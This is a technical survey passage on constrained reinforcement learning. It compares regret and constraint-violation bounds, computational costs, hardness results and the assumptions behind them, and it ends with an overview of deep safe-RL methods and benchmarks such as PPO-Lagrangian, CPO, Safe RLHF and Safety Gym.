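Unichain problems need a different analysis. The robot that returns to its depot after every delivery is there at every second step, so the probability of finding it there never settles. *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (2025) explains, for unconstrained problems, that gradient estimates from short runs are not viable in this case because they need such probabilities to settle. Yu, Bae and Lee report that Satheesh and Aggarwal (2026) nevertheless reach √T bounds for constrained unichain problems,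 in expectation and apart from approximation errors in the policy and the critic. The violation bound in that work is based on the average utility of each policy, not the utility that the agent collects along the way.

### Comparing the guarantees

| Algorithm | Environment | Movement between states | Regret and signed violation | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues, joint optimisation | Linear | Best averages independent of start | Õ(√(d³T)) | No |
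| Same paper, artificial episodes | Linear | Best averages independent of start | Õ((dT)^(3/4)) | Yes |
| Same paper, policy-based | Linear | Uniform mixing, every policy explores | Õ(√T) | Yes |
| PD-LSCVI-UCB | Linear, finite states | Weakly communicating | Õ(T^(2/3)) | Time grows with S |
| SA-CVI-UCB | Finite states | Weakly communicating | Õ(√T) | Yes, for small S |
| Bai and colleagues | General policies | Ergodic | Õ(T^(4/5)) + T√ε_bias | Yes |
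| Satheesh and Aggarwal | General policies | Unichain | Õ(√T) + approximation errors | Yes |

No efficient algorithm yet achieves √T regret for weakly communicating problems with linear features. A designer can sometimes avoid this limitation by making the task episodic, for example by having a robot return to its depot every night. The guarantees for episodic linear CMDPs then apply.

A designer who keeps the task endless should also check how long the robot could violate the constraint without exceeding the bound. For PD-LSCVI-UCB with d = 10, spans of 3, γ = 0.1 and a limit of b = 1/2, the violation bound over a billion steps (32 years at one step per second) is about 15 million units. The robot could save no energy for almost a year and stay within it.

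## Counting the computation each method needs

The bounds so far cover the number of episodes or samples but not the agent's computation between them. An algorithm is statistically efficient if it needs few samples and computationally efficient if it needs few operations, and it can be the first without being the second. For average-reward problems, Ghosh and colleagues call their √(d³T) algorithm computationally inefficient. Their computationally efficient variant has a slower (dT)^(3/4) rate, which in the earlier example meant 2.6 billion steps instead of 900,000.

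Kitamura and colleagues call an algorithm computationally efficient if the computation it needs is polynomial in the problem parameters, excluding the number of states. Here those parameters are d, H, K and the number of actions A. An algorithm can meet this definition and still be impractical to run, because K² is polynomial and the theorems often need a very large K. The examples below use d = A = H = 10, set constants and logarithms to one, and assume a computer that performs 10¹² operations per second, a rate that one graphics processor can reach.

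### Refitting old data in a linear MDP

In a linear MDP, the agent recomputes all its regression targets in every episode. By episode k it has stored about Hk next states. For each next state it needs the value of all A actions, and computing the bonus for one action takes d² operations. Episode k therefore takes about d²AHk operations, and the total over K episodes grows like K².

Yu and colleagues give the running time of adaptive FTRL as O(d³HK + d²AHK²), where the first term comes from computing the determinants that decide when a new epoch starts. For K = 10⁶, the first term is 10¹⁰ operations and the second is 10¹⁶, which take about three hours. The policy update adds little computation because it has a closed form. Soft-max value iteration also refits to all its data and has the same K² term.

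The squared term matters more at the run lengths the theorems require. Adaptive FTRL's bound falls to about 0.5 units of lost reward per episode after 10⁸ episodes, and that run takes 10²⁰ operations, or three years. Near the end, the computation for each episode takes one second. This causes no delay for a robot whose episodes last longer than that, but with a fast simulator, regression takes up nearly all the time.

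The regret depends on the number of actions only through its logarithm, but the operation count is proportional to the number of actions. A grid of a million steering angles would raise the count from 10¹⁶ operations to 10²¹, which would take 32 years. Memory use also grows with the length of the run. Ghosh and colleagues store the features of every action in every visited state, about dAT numbers, which take up 8 gigabytes for a million episodes.

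None of these counts depends on the number of states, because the agent evaluates its formulas only in states it has visited. Yu and colleagues assume feature access, meaning that the agent can look up φ(s,a) directly. If a large neural network computes φ, each new lookup requires a pass through that network.

### The sum over next states in a linear mixture

In a linear mixture MDP, old targets stay valid, so the agent does not have to refit them. Ding and colleagues give the running time of OPDOP as O(d²AT), which is only 10¹⁰ operations for a million episodes. This count leaves out two parts of the computation that can be much larger.

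Ding and colleagues assume that computing or sampling the sum over next states in ψ_V(s,a) takes O(dT) time in total. But the value of each next state contains sums over the states that follow it, and so on to the end of the episode. With 10 sampled next states for each of 10 actions, every further step multiplies the work by 100. For an episode of H = 10 steps, computing one value at the start would take 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ evaluations.

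If different paths lead to the same states, the agent can avoid this by storing the states' values in a table. A robot that moves one cell at a time on a square grid can reach at most 841 cells in 20 steps. A table would not help an agent that observes camera images, because they almost never repeat.

Computing the policy also adds hidden work, because OPDOP's action probabilities are a product with one factor per past episode. Ding and colleagues note that the agent can update them from the previous episode's probabilities, but this works only in states where it has kept those probabilities. In a new state it must compute all the factors, so the total computation again has a K² term.

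Yu and colleagues' count for PD-POWERS is min(d³AHK², SAK) + d³HK. For K = 10⁶, d³AHK² is 10¹⁷, and SAK, the count when using a table, is smaller if there are fewer than 10¹⁰ states. The algorithm also makes O(HK) calls to an integration oracle, a subroutine that returns a sum over all next states. The count excludes the computation inside the oracle.

So few calls are enough only if every transition feature splits into two factors, ψ_i(s,a,s′) = x_i(s,a)·y_i(s′). The agent can then compute one sum per step and reuse it for every state and action. But in that case

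P_h(s′|s,a) = Σᵢ x_i(s,a) · θ_i·y_i(s′),

which is linear in the known features x(s,a), so the transitions are also those of a linear MDP with d features. By Lee and Oh's bound, the robot's map of a million cells would then need at least 500,000 features instead of 2. The operation count thus covers far fewer environments than the regret bound does.

### Searching for the price in every episode

The linear programs that limit hard violation in finite-state problems do not extend easily to function approximation with features. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the published versions for linear MDPs either keep one variable for each state-action pair or need a simulator and a known core set, which is difficult to find.

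Their own price search raises Y from 0 towards √K in steps of

η = 1 / ( K^(1.5H) · d^(H−1) · H·log A ),

and every step takes a complete backward pass through the data. Kitamura and colleagues put the cost at K^H, which is 10³⁰ for K = 1,000 and H = 10. Even if a pass took one operation, a supercomputer with 10¹⁸ operations per second would need 30,000 years. The prescribed η gives a still larger worst case, about 10⁵⁷ passes per episode.

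The steps are so small because the effect of a change in Y compounds backward through the episode. A change of ε in Y can change the value at a single step by about √K·H·ε, since the soft-max parameter α grows like √K. The regression for the preceding step can multiply this change by dK, and the soft-max there multiplies it by another √K. After H steps the factor is about K^(1.5H)·d^(H−1).

With the larger steps Ghosh and colleagues used in their experiment, a run of 300,000 episodes needs at most 3 million passes per episode, or about 5,500 if the right Lagrange multiplier is near 1. They left developing a faster search with a guarantee to future work.

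OPSE-LCMDP instead finds the constraint's multiplier by bisection, and Kitamura and colleagues bound the number of passes by Õ(H) per episode, which is about 230 for K = 10⁶. If each pass takes as many operations as one in adaptive FTRL, the run takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or a little under a month.

The same idea would probably repair the price search. The agent would test Y = √K first. If √K fails the test, the agent uses it anyway, and the existing argument for episodes at the cap bounds the violation. If √K succeeds and 0 fails, repeatedly halving the interval between them finds a price at which the utility estimate is barely above b, as the regret proof requires. For K = 1,000, this would take about 190 passes instead of 10⁵⁷.

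This many halvings need more precision than 64-bit floating-point numbers offer. They store 53 binary digits, so the two ends of the interval become indistinguishable after roughly 50 to 70 halvings. At that precision, OPSE-LCMDP would still run only policies that passed its safety test, but the proof would no longer bound the lost reward.

| Algorithm | Operations for K = 10⁶ | What the count takes for granted |
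|---|---|---|
| OPDOP | 10¹⁰ as stated | Cheap sums over next states, stored action probabilities |
| Adaptive FTRL | 10¹⁶ | Feature lookup |
| PD-POWERS | 10¹⁷ | About 10⁷ calls to the integration oracle |
| OPSE-LCMDP | 2 × 10¹⁸ | Feature lookup, high-precision arithmetic |
| Price search, using K^H | 10⁶⁰ per episode | Feature lookup |

Yu and colleagues also list the computation needed by APMPO, the algorithm in *Towards Achieving Optimal Strong Regret and Constraint Violation*, as independent of the number of states.

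OPSE-LCMDP runs in polynomial time, but it is impractical for the number of episodes its theorem requires. Its bound guarantees an average regret of 1 only after about 10¹³ episodes, and the regressions for a run that long would take about 5 × 10³² operations, or 10¹³ years.

Policy-gradient methods need much less computation because they do not return to old data. PD-ANPG processes each sample once, using a number of operations proportional to the number of policy weights. With its 10⁷ samples and a network of 10⁷ weights, it needs roughly 10¹⁴ operations, which take a couple of minutes. This reduction depends on assuming that the data already cover the important situations, so the agent never has to compute where it is uncertain.

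### Optimism over a general function class

With linear features, the agent has a formula for its uncertainty about each action and can add the bonus one step at a time. A general class F of value functions has no such formula, so the algorithms with regret bounds for complete classes keep all candidate functions consistent with the data and choose the most optimistic one.

A candidate is a list of functions f_1, …, f_H, one per step. The agent compares f_h with the targets r + max_a′ f_{h+1}(s′,a′). The candidate is consistent if, at every step, its squared error is at most β larger than that of the best function in F for the same targets. The agent then has to solve

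maximise max_a f_1(s₁,a) over all consistent candidates.

Ordinary regression cannot do this, because f_{h+1} appears in the targets for f_h and the agent has to choose all H functions together. Even when every f_h is linear, the maximum in the targets can make the set of consistent candidates non-convex, so gradient ascent may end at a poor solution. Trying every candidate is infeasible. If each function has ten parameters that can each take 100 values, there are 10²⁰ functions per step and 10²⁰⁰ candidates for ten steps. In a constrained problem, each candidate also needs a matching list of utility functions.

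### Why linear optimal values are not enough

Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first evidence that in some settings even a clever search cannot be fast. They assume that the optimal state values and action values are linear in d known features, that transitions are deterministic and that there are only two actions. Earlier work had shown that a number of samples polynomial in d is enough in this setting. Kane and colleagues prove that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can find a policy within 1/4 of the best value unless NP = RP. That would mean that randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists doubt.

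The proof turns a logic puzzle into a reinforcement learning problem. The puzzle has v true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". The task is to satisfy every clause, and there is at most one solution. In the version with three actions, each state is an assignment of the variables. The environment presents a clause that the assignment violates, and the agent flips one of its three variables. At least one of the three must differ from its value in the solution, so some flip always brings the agent closer. Reaching the solution earns a large reward.

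The values are linear in known features because they are a polynomial in the distance between an assignment w and the solution w*. If we write true as +1 and false as −1, w and w* differ on (v − ⟨w,w*⟩)/2 of the v variables. This distance is linear in w, with the solution as the unknown weights. A polynomial in the distance is linear in products of the entries of w, which serve as the features. To keep the values linear, the environment must also give some reward when an episode ends without a solution. Kane and colleagues make that reward so unlikely that a polynomial-time algorithm almost certainly receives only zeros.

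An agent with unlimited computing power needs few samples. It finds an assignment that satisfies every clause it has seen, then queries the actions in the corresponding state. It either learns that the assignment is a solution or sees a new clause, so it needs at most one more query than there are clauses. The hard part is finding each assignment, which requires solving a satisfiability problem.

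The result also applies to constrained problems, because a problem without constraints is a special case. If we add a utility of 1 at every step and set b = 0, every policy meets the limit with the largest possible Slater constant, and the violation is always zero. A polynomial-time algorithm with √K regret under this linearity assumption would find a near-optimal policy and so solve the puzzle. A simulator does not help, because the theorem already lets the algorithm query any state and action.

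Adaptive FTRL is consistent with this because it assumes linear transitions, not just linear optimal values. Each flip leads to exactly one next state, so by Lee and Oh's argument a linear MDP would need one feature for every assignment a flip can produce.

Later results are stronger. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove a lower bound exponential in d and H. It relies on the Randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that randomised algorithms need exponential time for logic puzzles of this type. Karimi (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, assumes linear values for every policy in a chosen set instead of just the best policy. Learning is still NP-hard for a set of greedy policies, and for soft-max policies it takes time exponential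 in d under the same hypothesis. Linear values for only the soft-max policies an algorithm might use therefore do not guarantee efficient learning in general.

These theorems concern the worst environment that fits the assumptions, and a practical task such as delivery routing need not contain a hard logic puzzle. Kane and colleagues suggest that extra structure, such as a fixed gap between the best action and the others, can make learning tractable.

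### Recognising a claim that depends on an oracle

The term "oracle-efficient" can mean that an algorithm makes only polynomially many calls to some subroutine. This count excludes the computation inside each call, as in the theorems for low-rank CMDPs.

Some subroutines have good practical substitutes. For example, gradient descent usually fits a neural network well by maximum likelihood, although it isn't guaranteed to find the best fit. There is no comparable standard method for finding the most optimistic function consistent with the data.

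The pseudocode is the best place to find a method's oracle calls. Maximizing or minimizing over a whole class of functions, models or policies is an oracle call, even if the paper doesn't use the word, and so is integrating over next states. Ding and colleagues say OPDOP avoids the oracle solvers that earlier Lagrangian methods need, but its evaluation step contains such an integral. The PD-POWERS paper, by contrast, lists its oracle as a limitation.

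It also matters whether the regret bound includes a term for the subroutine's error. Without one, the bound does not cover a version that uses gradient descent instead. "Sample-efficient" in an abstract does not describe running time, and an operation count is useful only after substituting the value of K at which the regret bound becomes informative.

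## Checking the assumptions against a neural-network agent

Even a bound with an acceptable number of episodes and a feasible operation count does not apply if the agent or its environment breaks one of its assumptions. The typical deep agent checked here has a policy network and two critic networks, one estimating future reward and the other future utility. Each network ends in a layer of 256 units. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and training lasts ten million steps, a common length for benchmark runs. The dual variable Y rises while the agent violates its constraint, and when training ends, the operator keeps the last weights.

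It saves effort to do the cheapest checks first:

1. Read off what the theorem bounds: signed or hard violation, during training or afterwards, for each policy or for an average.
2. Insert d, H and K, and compare the result with HK, the largest possible regret.
3. Look for assumptions that fail by inspection.
4. Test the others on data from outside the training run. Such a test can refute an assumption, but it can rarely confirm one.
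5. If an assumption holds only approximately, find the term in the bound that contains the error. Without such a term, the theorem does not apply.

| Assumption | Test | What a deep agent has instead | What breaks if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact linearity in known features | Fit returns of several policies on the frozen last layer | Features that change during training | Confidence intervals and the safety tests built on them |
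| Positive, known Slater constant | Train for utility alone and measure the margin | A cap on Y set by hand, or none | The price may stay too low to enforce the limit |
| Known safe action or policy | Run the fallback from many states | At best a hand-written controller | Zero-violation guarantees |
| Optimism bonuses | Look in the code for a term that grows where data are scarce | Random action noise | The agent may never find the best policy |
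| Finite actions | Inspect the action space | Often continuous motor commands | Sums and maxima over actions |
| Mixing | Run one policy from different states and compare its long-run averages | Resets between episodes | Estimates from a single unbroken run |
| Fisher non-degeneracy | Look for weights that do not affect the policy | Redundant weights | The sample counts of PD-ANPG and similar methods |
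| Small transfer error | Fit on the agent's states, then measure the error on a better policy's | An unknown error | A loss that more training does not remove |
| Deployment of the averaged policy | Inspect the deployment code | The last weights | Every bound on an average |

### The size of the bounds

We treat the 256 units of the last layer as the features and set all constants and logarithms to one. These assumptions are generous, especially for the linear mixture model, whose features would have to describe transitions. Ten million steps make 10⁴ episodes of 1,000 steps each, so the regret cannot exceed HK = 10⁷.

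| Regret bound | Falls below HK after | Size at 10⁴ episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mixture, dH³√K | 6.6 × 10¹⁶ episodes | 2.6 million times HK |
| Linear MDP, √(d³H⁴K) | 1.7 × 10¹³ episodes | 41,000 times HK |

A simulator running a million steps per second would need more than 500 years for 1.7 × 10¹³ episodes. A table in Zhou and colleagues misprints the second bound as √(d³H³K), with K where the original has T, which would lower the episode count to 1.7 × 10¹⁰.

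A smaller network would not help much. The linear-MDP bound is informative only if the number of episodes K exceeds d³H², which is a million for episodes of 1,000 steps even with a single feature. With episodes of ten steps, 10⁴ episodes would be enough only if the model had at most four features.

In a linear MDP, the optimism bonus is scaled by a width β of order dH, here 256,000. Each step of the episode has its own regression, which gains one observation per episode, so after 10⁴ episodes the bonus for a feature vector of length 1 is still at least about 2,560. No value can exceed 1,000, so an agent with the theoretical bonus would keep nearly all its estimates at that cap for the entire run and have no reason to prefer one action to another.

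Policy-gradient methods have no bonus, but their guarantees also require too many samples. With a discount factor of 0.99, the effective horizon is 100. To bring the error down to a tenth of the largest possible total reward, PD-ANPG needs about 100⁷/10² = 10¹² samples, but the run has only ten million steps. The lower bound that Mondal and Aggarwal quote gives 10⁸ samples, so loose proofs explain only part of the gap.

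These formulas all describe the hardest environment that fits the assumptions, and a particular task may be much easier, as the job-scheduling simulation of Ghosh and colleagues was. The size check therefore shows that the deep agent has no guarantee, but not that it will fail.

### Can 256 features describe the environment?

Many physics simulators are deterministic, so each action in a given state has exactly one possible next state. Lee and Oh's lower bound on the number of features, ⌊S/U⌋, then equals S. An exact linear MDP with deterministic transitions and 256 features can therefore have at most 256 states, far fewer than a simulated robot has.

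The model still fails if we allow a small error. Take any number of state-action pairs that lead to different next states, and write the model's probabilities for those next states in a square matrix with one row per pair. The true matrix is the identity. If the absolute errors in each row add up to less than 1, each diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, so the matrix has full rank. A model with 256 features gives a matrix of rank at most 256. So however many pairs the agent visits, at most 256 with different next states can have a total error below 1. An error of 1 is no better than that of a model that assigns probability zero to every next state.

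The argument applies to any 256 features, whether a designer chose them or a network learned them, so it also limits the low-rank results, where the agent learns its features. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the true model belongs to a finite class. A class of networks is finite because a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. But with ten million 32-bit weights, the natural logarithm of the class size is about 220 million, more than the number of steps in the run, and there is no reason to expect any model in the class to be exactly right.

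A weaker condition, low inherent Bellman error, may still hold. The algorithms use the transitions only to compute the reward plus the expected value of the next state. The inherent Bellman error is the largest distance between this quantity and its best linear fit, over all value functions in the linear class. It can be small even if the transition model is poor.

In an approximately linear MDP, the action values of every policy are approximately linear in the features (*Achieving Constant Regret in Linear Markov Decision Processes*, 2024). To test this, the designer can freeze the last layer, run several very different policies from many state-action pairs, and fit their returns on the 256 features. A large error on held-out data for any one policy refutes the assumption that the MDP is approximately linear. The test has to cover utility as well as reward, because features that a critic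 learned for reward may carry no information about harm.

Passing the test is weak evidence that the error is small enough for the bound to be informative. The bound is informative only if the error ζ per step is below 1/(dH), about 4 × 10⁻⁶. Detecting an average error that small in a quantity between 0 and 1 takes about (dH)² = 6.6 × 10¹⁰ samples, thousands of times as many as the training run uses.

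The features also change during training. The matrix Λ, which tracks how much past data lies in each feature direction, then sums vectors from different versions of the network, so its bonuses no longer measure uncertainty about the current version. Roknilamouki and colleagues, whose per-step method uses features to certify actions as safe, leave the irregular feature spaces of deep reinforcement learning to future work.

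### What a model error does to regret

For approximately linear problems without a constraint, *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves regret of

Õ( dH²ζ·K + √(d³H⁴K) ).

This has the same form as the result of Jin and colleagues, except that ζ is now an average error rather than the worst error over all states. ζ can therefore be small even if a model is badly wrong in states that the agent's policies rarely reach.

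More data shrinks the learning term, which comes from noise, but not the model-error term, which is a bias. With d = H = 10 and ζ = 0.001, the bound on the average loss per episode is 1 + √(10⁷/K), where the 1 comes from model error and the second term from learning. The two terms are equal after ten million episodes. After a billion, the learning term is 0.1 and the model-error term is still 1.

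No algorithm can remove the linear term in general. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) has the same kind of term in its bound and notes that even an oracle learner incurs a loss proportional to K times the inherent Bellman error. *Near-optimal Representation Learning for Linear Bandits and Linear RL* (2021) proves a lower bound with a term proportional to both this error and the length of the run.

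These results concern reward alone, but the same reasoning applies to the constraint. Suppose the delivery robot must save 8 units of energy, and a route saves 7.5, but the best linear fit estimates 8.5. More data narrows the confidence interval around 8.5, so the route eventually passes even a pessimistic safety test. The robot then misses its limit by 0.5 in every later round that uses the route. The total violation grows linearly with the number of these rounds, so the guarantee of zero violation is false.

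A designer who knows that utility estimates are off by at most e can test against b + e instead of b. The known safe policy then needs a margin γ above 2e, because its own estimate may be too low by as much as e. In the example e is 1, so the side streets' margin of 2 is just too small.

### The limit, the fallback and exploration

The Slater condition is the easiest assumption to verify. The designer trains a network with the agent's architecture to maximise utility alone, then measures its average utility on fresh episodes. The architecture must match because Mondal and Aggarwal require the safe policy to lie within the policy class. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average over n episodes with totals between 0 and H exceeds the true value by more than H√(log(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. For H = 1,000, 10,000 episodes and δ = 5%, that is about 12 units, so a measured margin of 50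 establishes with 95% confidence that γ is at least about 38. If Y stays at its cap during training while the agent still misses the limit, either the designer overstated γ or the optimiser is failing to find the safe policies that exist.

A safe fallback is harder to establish. If it succeeds in n independent trials, its failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that it fails at most once in ten million uses on average therefore takes about 30 million trials without a failure. The trials must also start from the states in which the learning agent will need the fallback, which nobody knows before training.

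With a safe starting policy, a policy-gradient method can stay safe while it learns. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, analyse an algorithm that climbs the gradient of

V_r(π) + η·log( V_g(π) − b ).

The logarithm acts as a multiplier of η/(V_g − b) on the constraint, which grows without limit as the margin V_g − b shrinks. For the delivery robot with η = 0.1, the multiplier reaches its correct value of 1 at a margin of 0.1, so the robot settles at 8.1 saved units and 7.9 parcels. If the steps are small enough not to overshoot the limit, every policy during training meets the constraint with high probability, and the last one is near-optimal up to the transfer error. The method needs no simulator, but it takes Õ(ε⁻⁶) samples, which at ε = 0.1 is a hundred times the order of C-NPG-PDA's ε⁻⁴. The theorem also requires a bounded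 transfer error and a relaxed form of Fisher non-degeneracy, which restricts the networks it covers.

Random action noise is a poor substitute for an optimism bonus when reaching a reward takes a long sequence of correct choices. If an agent must choose correctly among four actions ten times in a row, random actions succeed about once in a million episodes, so a run of 10⁴ episodes has about a 1% chance of reaching the reward.

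Most of the value-based theorems clearly do not apply to continuous actions. Even with only ten settings per motor, a robot with 17 motors has 10¹⁷ possible actions, far too many to score one by one. Gaussian policies avoid this computation, but their guarantees depend on the policy-gradient assumptions.

The mixing assumption matters only for an agent that learns from one unbroken run. *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs* (Naskar and Aggarwal, 2026) assumes that every stationary policy keeps visiting every state. Any robot that can switch off its motor violates this, because a policy that always keeps the motor off stays in one state. If the operator already has a policy that mixes, *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) offers a partial remedy. Its method penalises the learner for deviating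 from that policy, and its central lemma bounds how much of the mixing carries over. The paper measures accuracy relative to the regularised problem and does not treat constraints.

### Fisher non-degeneracy and transfer error pull apart

Fisher non-degeneracy rules out redundant weights. In *On the Global Optimum Convergence of Momentum-based Policy Gradient* (2021), neural policies satisfy this assumption if the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its weights, has full column rank at all weights. *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods* (2023) gives a similar condition for Gaussian policies whose mean is a neural network. In *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026), the condition also depends on the architecture and the features.

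Ordinary neural networks violate this condition at some weights. For example, if a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights have no effect on the output. Networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, violate it at almost all weights. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 2 and halving its outgoing ones leaves the policy unchanged, so the Fisher matrix has an eigenvalue of zero. Ni and Kamgarpour show that neural soft-max policies stop satisfying even the relaxed form of the condition as they become nearly deterministic.

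The condition makes the Fisher matrix invertible and, as *On the Global Optimum Convergence of Momentum-based Policy Gradient* notes, implicitly guarantees that the agent can explore. Adding a small multiple of the identity to the matrix makes it invertible without providing any exploration, and the resulting update is no longer the one the theorem analyses.

According to *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal*, a sufficiently rich class, such as a highly parameterised network, has a small transfer error. But adding width and depth also adds the redundant weights that break the Fisher condition. A larger network can therefore satisfy the transfer-error assumption and a smaller one the Fisher condition, but a theorem such as PD-ANPG's needs the same network to satisfy both.

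Measuring the transfer error requires the optimal policy. As a proxy, one can fit the natural gradient direction w on the agent's own states and then measure its error on states from the best available policy, such as human demonstrations. A large error suggests that the transfer error may also be large, but a small one does not rule this out, because the optimal policy may visit different states.

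### Neural critics that stay close to their initial weights

Naskar and Aggarwal prove a result for critics that are deep networks. After K policy updates, the average reward gap and the average violation are both at most

Õ( 1/√K + √ε_bias + √ε_app ),

in expectation over the sampling and with high probability over the random initial weights. The best earlier rate for neural critics in constrained average-reward problems was K^(−1/4). The algorithm does not need to know the mixing time, but it does need the Slater constant to cap the dual variable.

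The proof uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes a very wide network whose weights move only slightly during training. In that regime the critic is nearly

Q(s,a; ζ₀) + (ζ − ζ₀)·∇Q(s,a; ζ₀),

where ζ₀ holds the initial weights and ζ the current ones. This is linear in the features ∇Q(s,a; ζ₀), which the random initialisation fixes before any learning. The algorithm projects the weights back into a small ball around ζ₀ whenever they leave it. So the theorem covers a neural network that does not learn features. The error ε_app is the distance between the true action values and the best critic of this linear form, and more data does not reduce it.

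The paper's bound on the critic's bias shrinks only with long training runs, but a long run for every policy update would use too many samples, so the algorithm randomises the length of each run. With probability 2^(−j) it trains for 2^j·H₀ iterations, where H₀ is a short base length, and multiplies the change over the second half of the run by 2^j. On average, these corrections add up to the result of the longest run. For K = 4,000, H₀ is 34, and the runs average about 200 iterations but have the same expected result as a run of 2,176.

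With constants set to one and the paper's logarithmic factors included, ten million steps are enough for about 4,000 policy updates. The theorem sets the critic's width equal to the length of its longest training run, which is of the same order, so the critic would be about 4,000 units wide instead of 256. A run of ten billion steps would need nearly a million units per layer and about 10¹² weights between two layers.

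The guarantee also requires ergodicity, finite states and actions, Fisher non-degeneracy and a small transfer error. If ε_bias and ε_app were both 10⁻⁴, the bound would allow a permanent loss of about 0.02 per step, or 20 over 1,000 steps.

### The duality gap of a policy network

Primal-dual training relies on strong duality, which holds for the set of all policies. A network can represent only some of them. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, bound what this costs in discounted problems. Suppose that for every policy some setting of the weights comes within ε of it in every state, where ε is the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities. With H the effective horizon, their theorem states that the optimal value of the network's dual problem is below the true optimum by at most

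(1 + Y_ε)·ε·H,

where Y_ε is the optimal price for a slightly stricter limit.

The formula appears to lack a factor of H. Their lemma bounds the change in the normalised distribution of visited states and actions by εH, and a discounted total is H times an average over that distribution. For example, suppose a robot earns 1 for each step on a narrow path, and a single wrong move ends its earnings. Every policy easily meets the constraint, so Y_ε = 0. If no setting of the network can bring the probability of a wrong move below 0.5%, ε is 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy earns 100 and the best network about 67, but the printed bound allows a loss of only 1. The corrected bound, (1 + Y_ε)·ε·H², is still proportional to ε. To guarantee a loss below 10 when Y_ε = 1, the network has to match every policy to within 0.0005 in every state.

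Common policy networks do not come that close. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that these networks usually output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. A Gaussian policy cannot represent an even choice between steering left and steering right around an obstacle, because its most likely action would be to drive straight ahead. Paternain and colleagues' convergence theorem also assumes that the learning algorithm nearly maximises the Lagrangian for every value of the Lagrange multipliers. Ding and colleagues object that it is unclear how to solve this non-convex problem.

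In a small experiment, an agent had to reach a goal over one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. The duality gap effectively vanished when an exact planner maximised the Lagrangian, and shrank more slowly with single gradient steps. The gap grew as the researchers merged more states, and the coarsest policy could not learn the task.

*Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) also stresses that a bound on the duality gap concerns only the optimal value and does not show that the dual problem yields a nearly feasible solution. In the delivery robot example, the gap is zero at the correct multiplier Y = 1, yet the main road also maximises the Lagrangian and violates the limit by 2. Under further assumptions that control the curvature of the dual function, the paper bounds both the objective value lost by the Lagrangian's maximisers and their constraint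 violation. It studies constrained learning in general, without the sequential decisions of a CMDP.

The same gap between policies and weights appears in work on language models. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) maximises a reward under a cost limit with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It proves bounds on lost reward and constraint violation, but leaves parameterised policies to future work because the problem can then be non-convex.

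### The policy the operator keeps

Even if every other assumption held, the guarantees in most primal-dual theorems would apply to a policy drawn at random from all the policies of the run, not to the one the operator keeps. The last-iterate theorem of Lu and colleagues avoids the random draw, but it does not cover deep networks.

The operator can instead test the final policy directly. If its measured utility over 10,000 fresh episodes of 1,000 steps is at least 12 units above b, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the policy meets the limit on average. If the operator uses the same episodes to pick the best of 100 saved policies, log(1/δ) becomes log(100/δ) and the required margin rises to 20 units. The test requires no assumptions about features, mixing or the Fisher matrix, but the episodes must be independent and drawn from deployment conditions. It does not bound the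 violations that occurred during training.

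## What deep safe reinforcement learning shows in experiments

No theorem covers the deep agent of the previous section, so the evidence about its safety comes from experiments. Most of them use simulated robots that earn reward for moving or reaching a goal and incur a cost for entering hazard zones, colliding or driving too fast. The average cost of an episode must stay below a limit.

### The standard methods and what they keep of the theory

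PPO-Lagrangian is the usual baseline. It modifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method that OPDOP builds on, by replacing the reward advantage A_r with A_r − Y·A_c, where A_c is the cost advantage and Y is the multiplier. After each batch of episodes, it adds η·(average episode cost − limit) to Y, keeping Y at or above zero.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel proposed in 2017, approximates reward and cost near the current policy and takes the small step that gains the most reward while keeping the approximate cost within the limit. If no such step exists, it takes one chosen only to reduce cost. CPO does not carry a Lagrange multiplier from one update to the next.

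Safe RLHF, by Dai and colleagues (2024), fine-tunes language models with a multiplier. People compare answers for helpfulness to train a reward model, and separately for harmlessness to train a cost model. PPO then maximises the reward, using the multiplier to keep the average cost below a limit. Because the limit applies to an average over prompts, very harmless answers can offset harmful ones.

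PPO-Lagrangian and Safe RLHF keep OPDOP's dual update and, roughly, its small policy steps. They drop the optimism bonuses, the mixing with a uniform policy and the confidence sets. They explore through the randomness of the policy, which PPO often encourages with a small entropy reward.

### The benchmarks

Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019, was the field's first widely shared set of robot tasks with separate reward and cost signals. Simple Lagrangian methods already did well on it. Its successor, Ji and colleagues' *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), has navigation tasks, in which a robot avoids hazards on its way to a goal, and velocity tasks, in which a walking robot must obey a speed limit.

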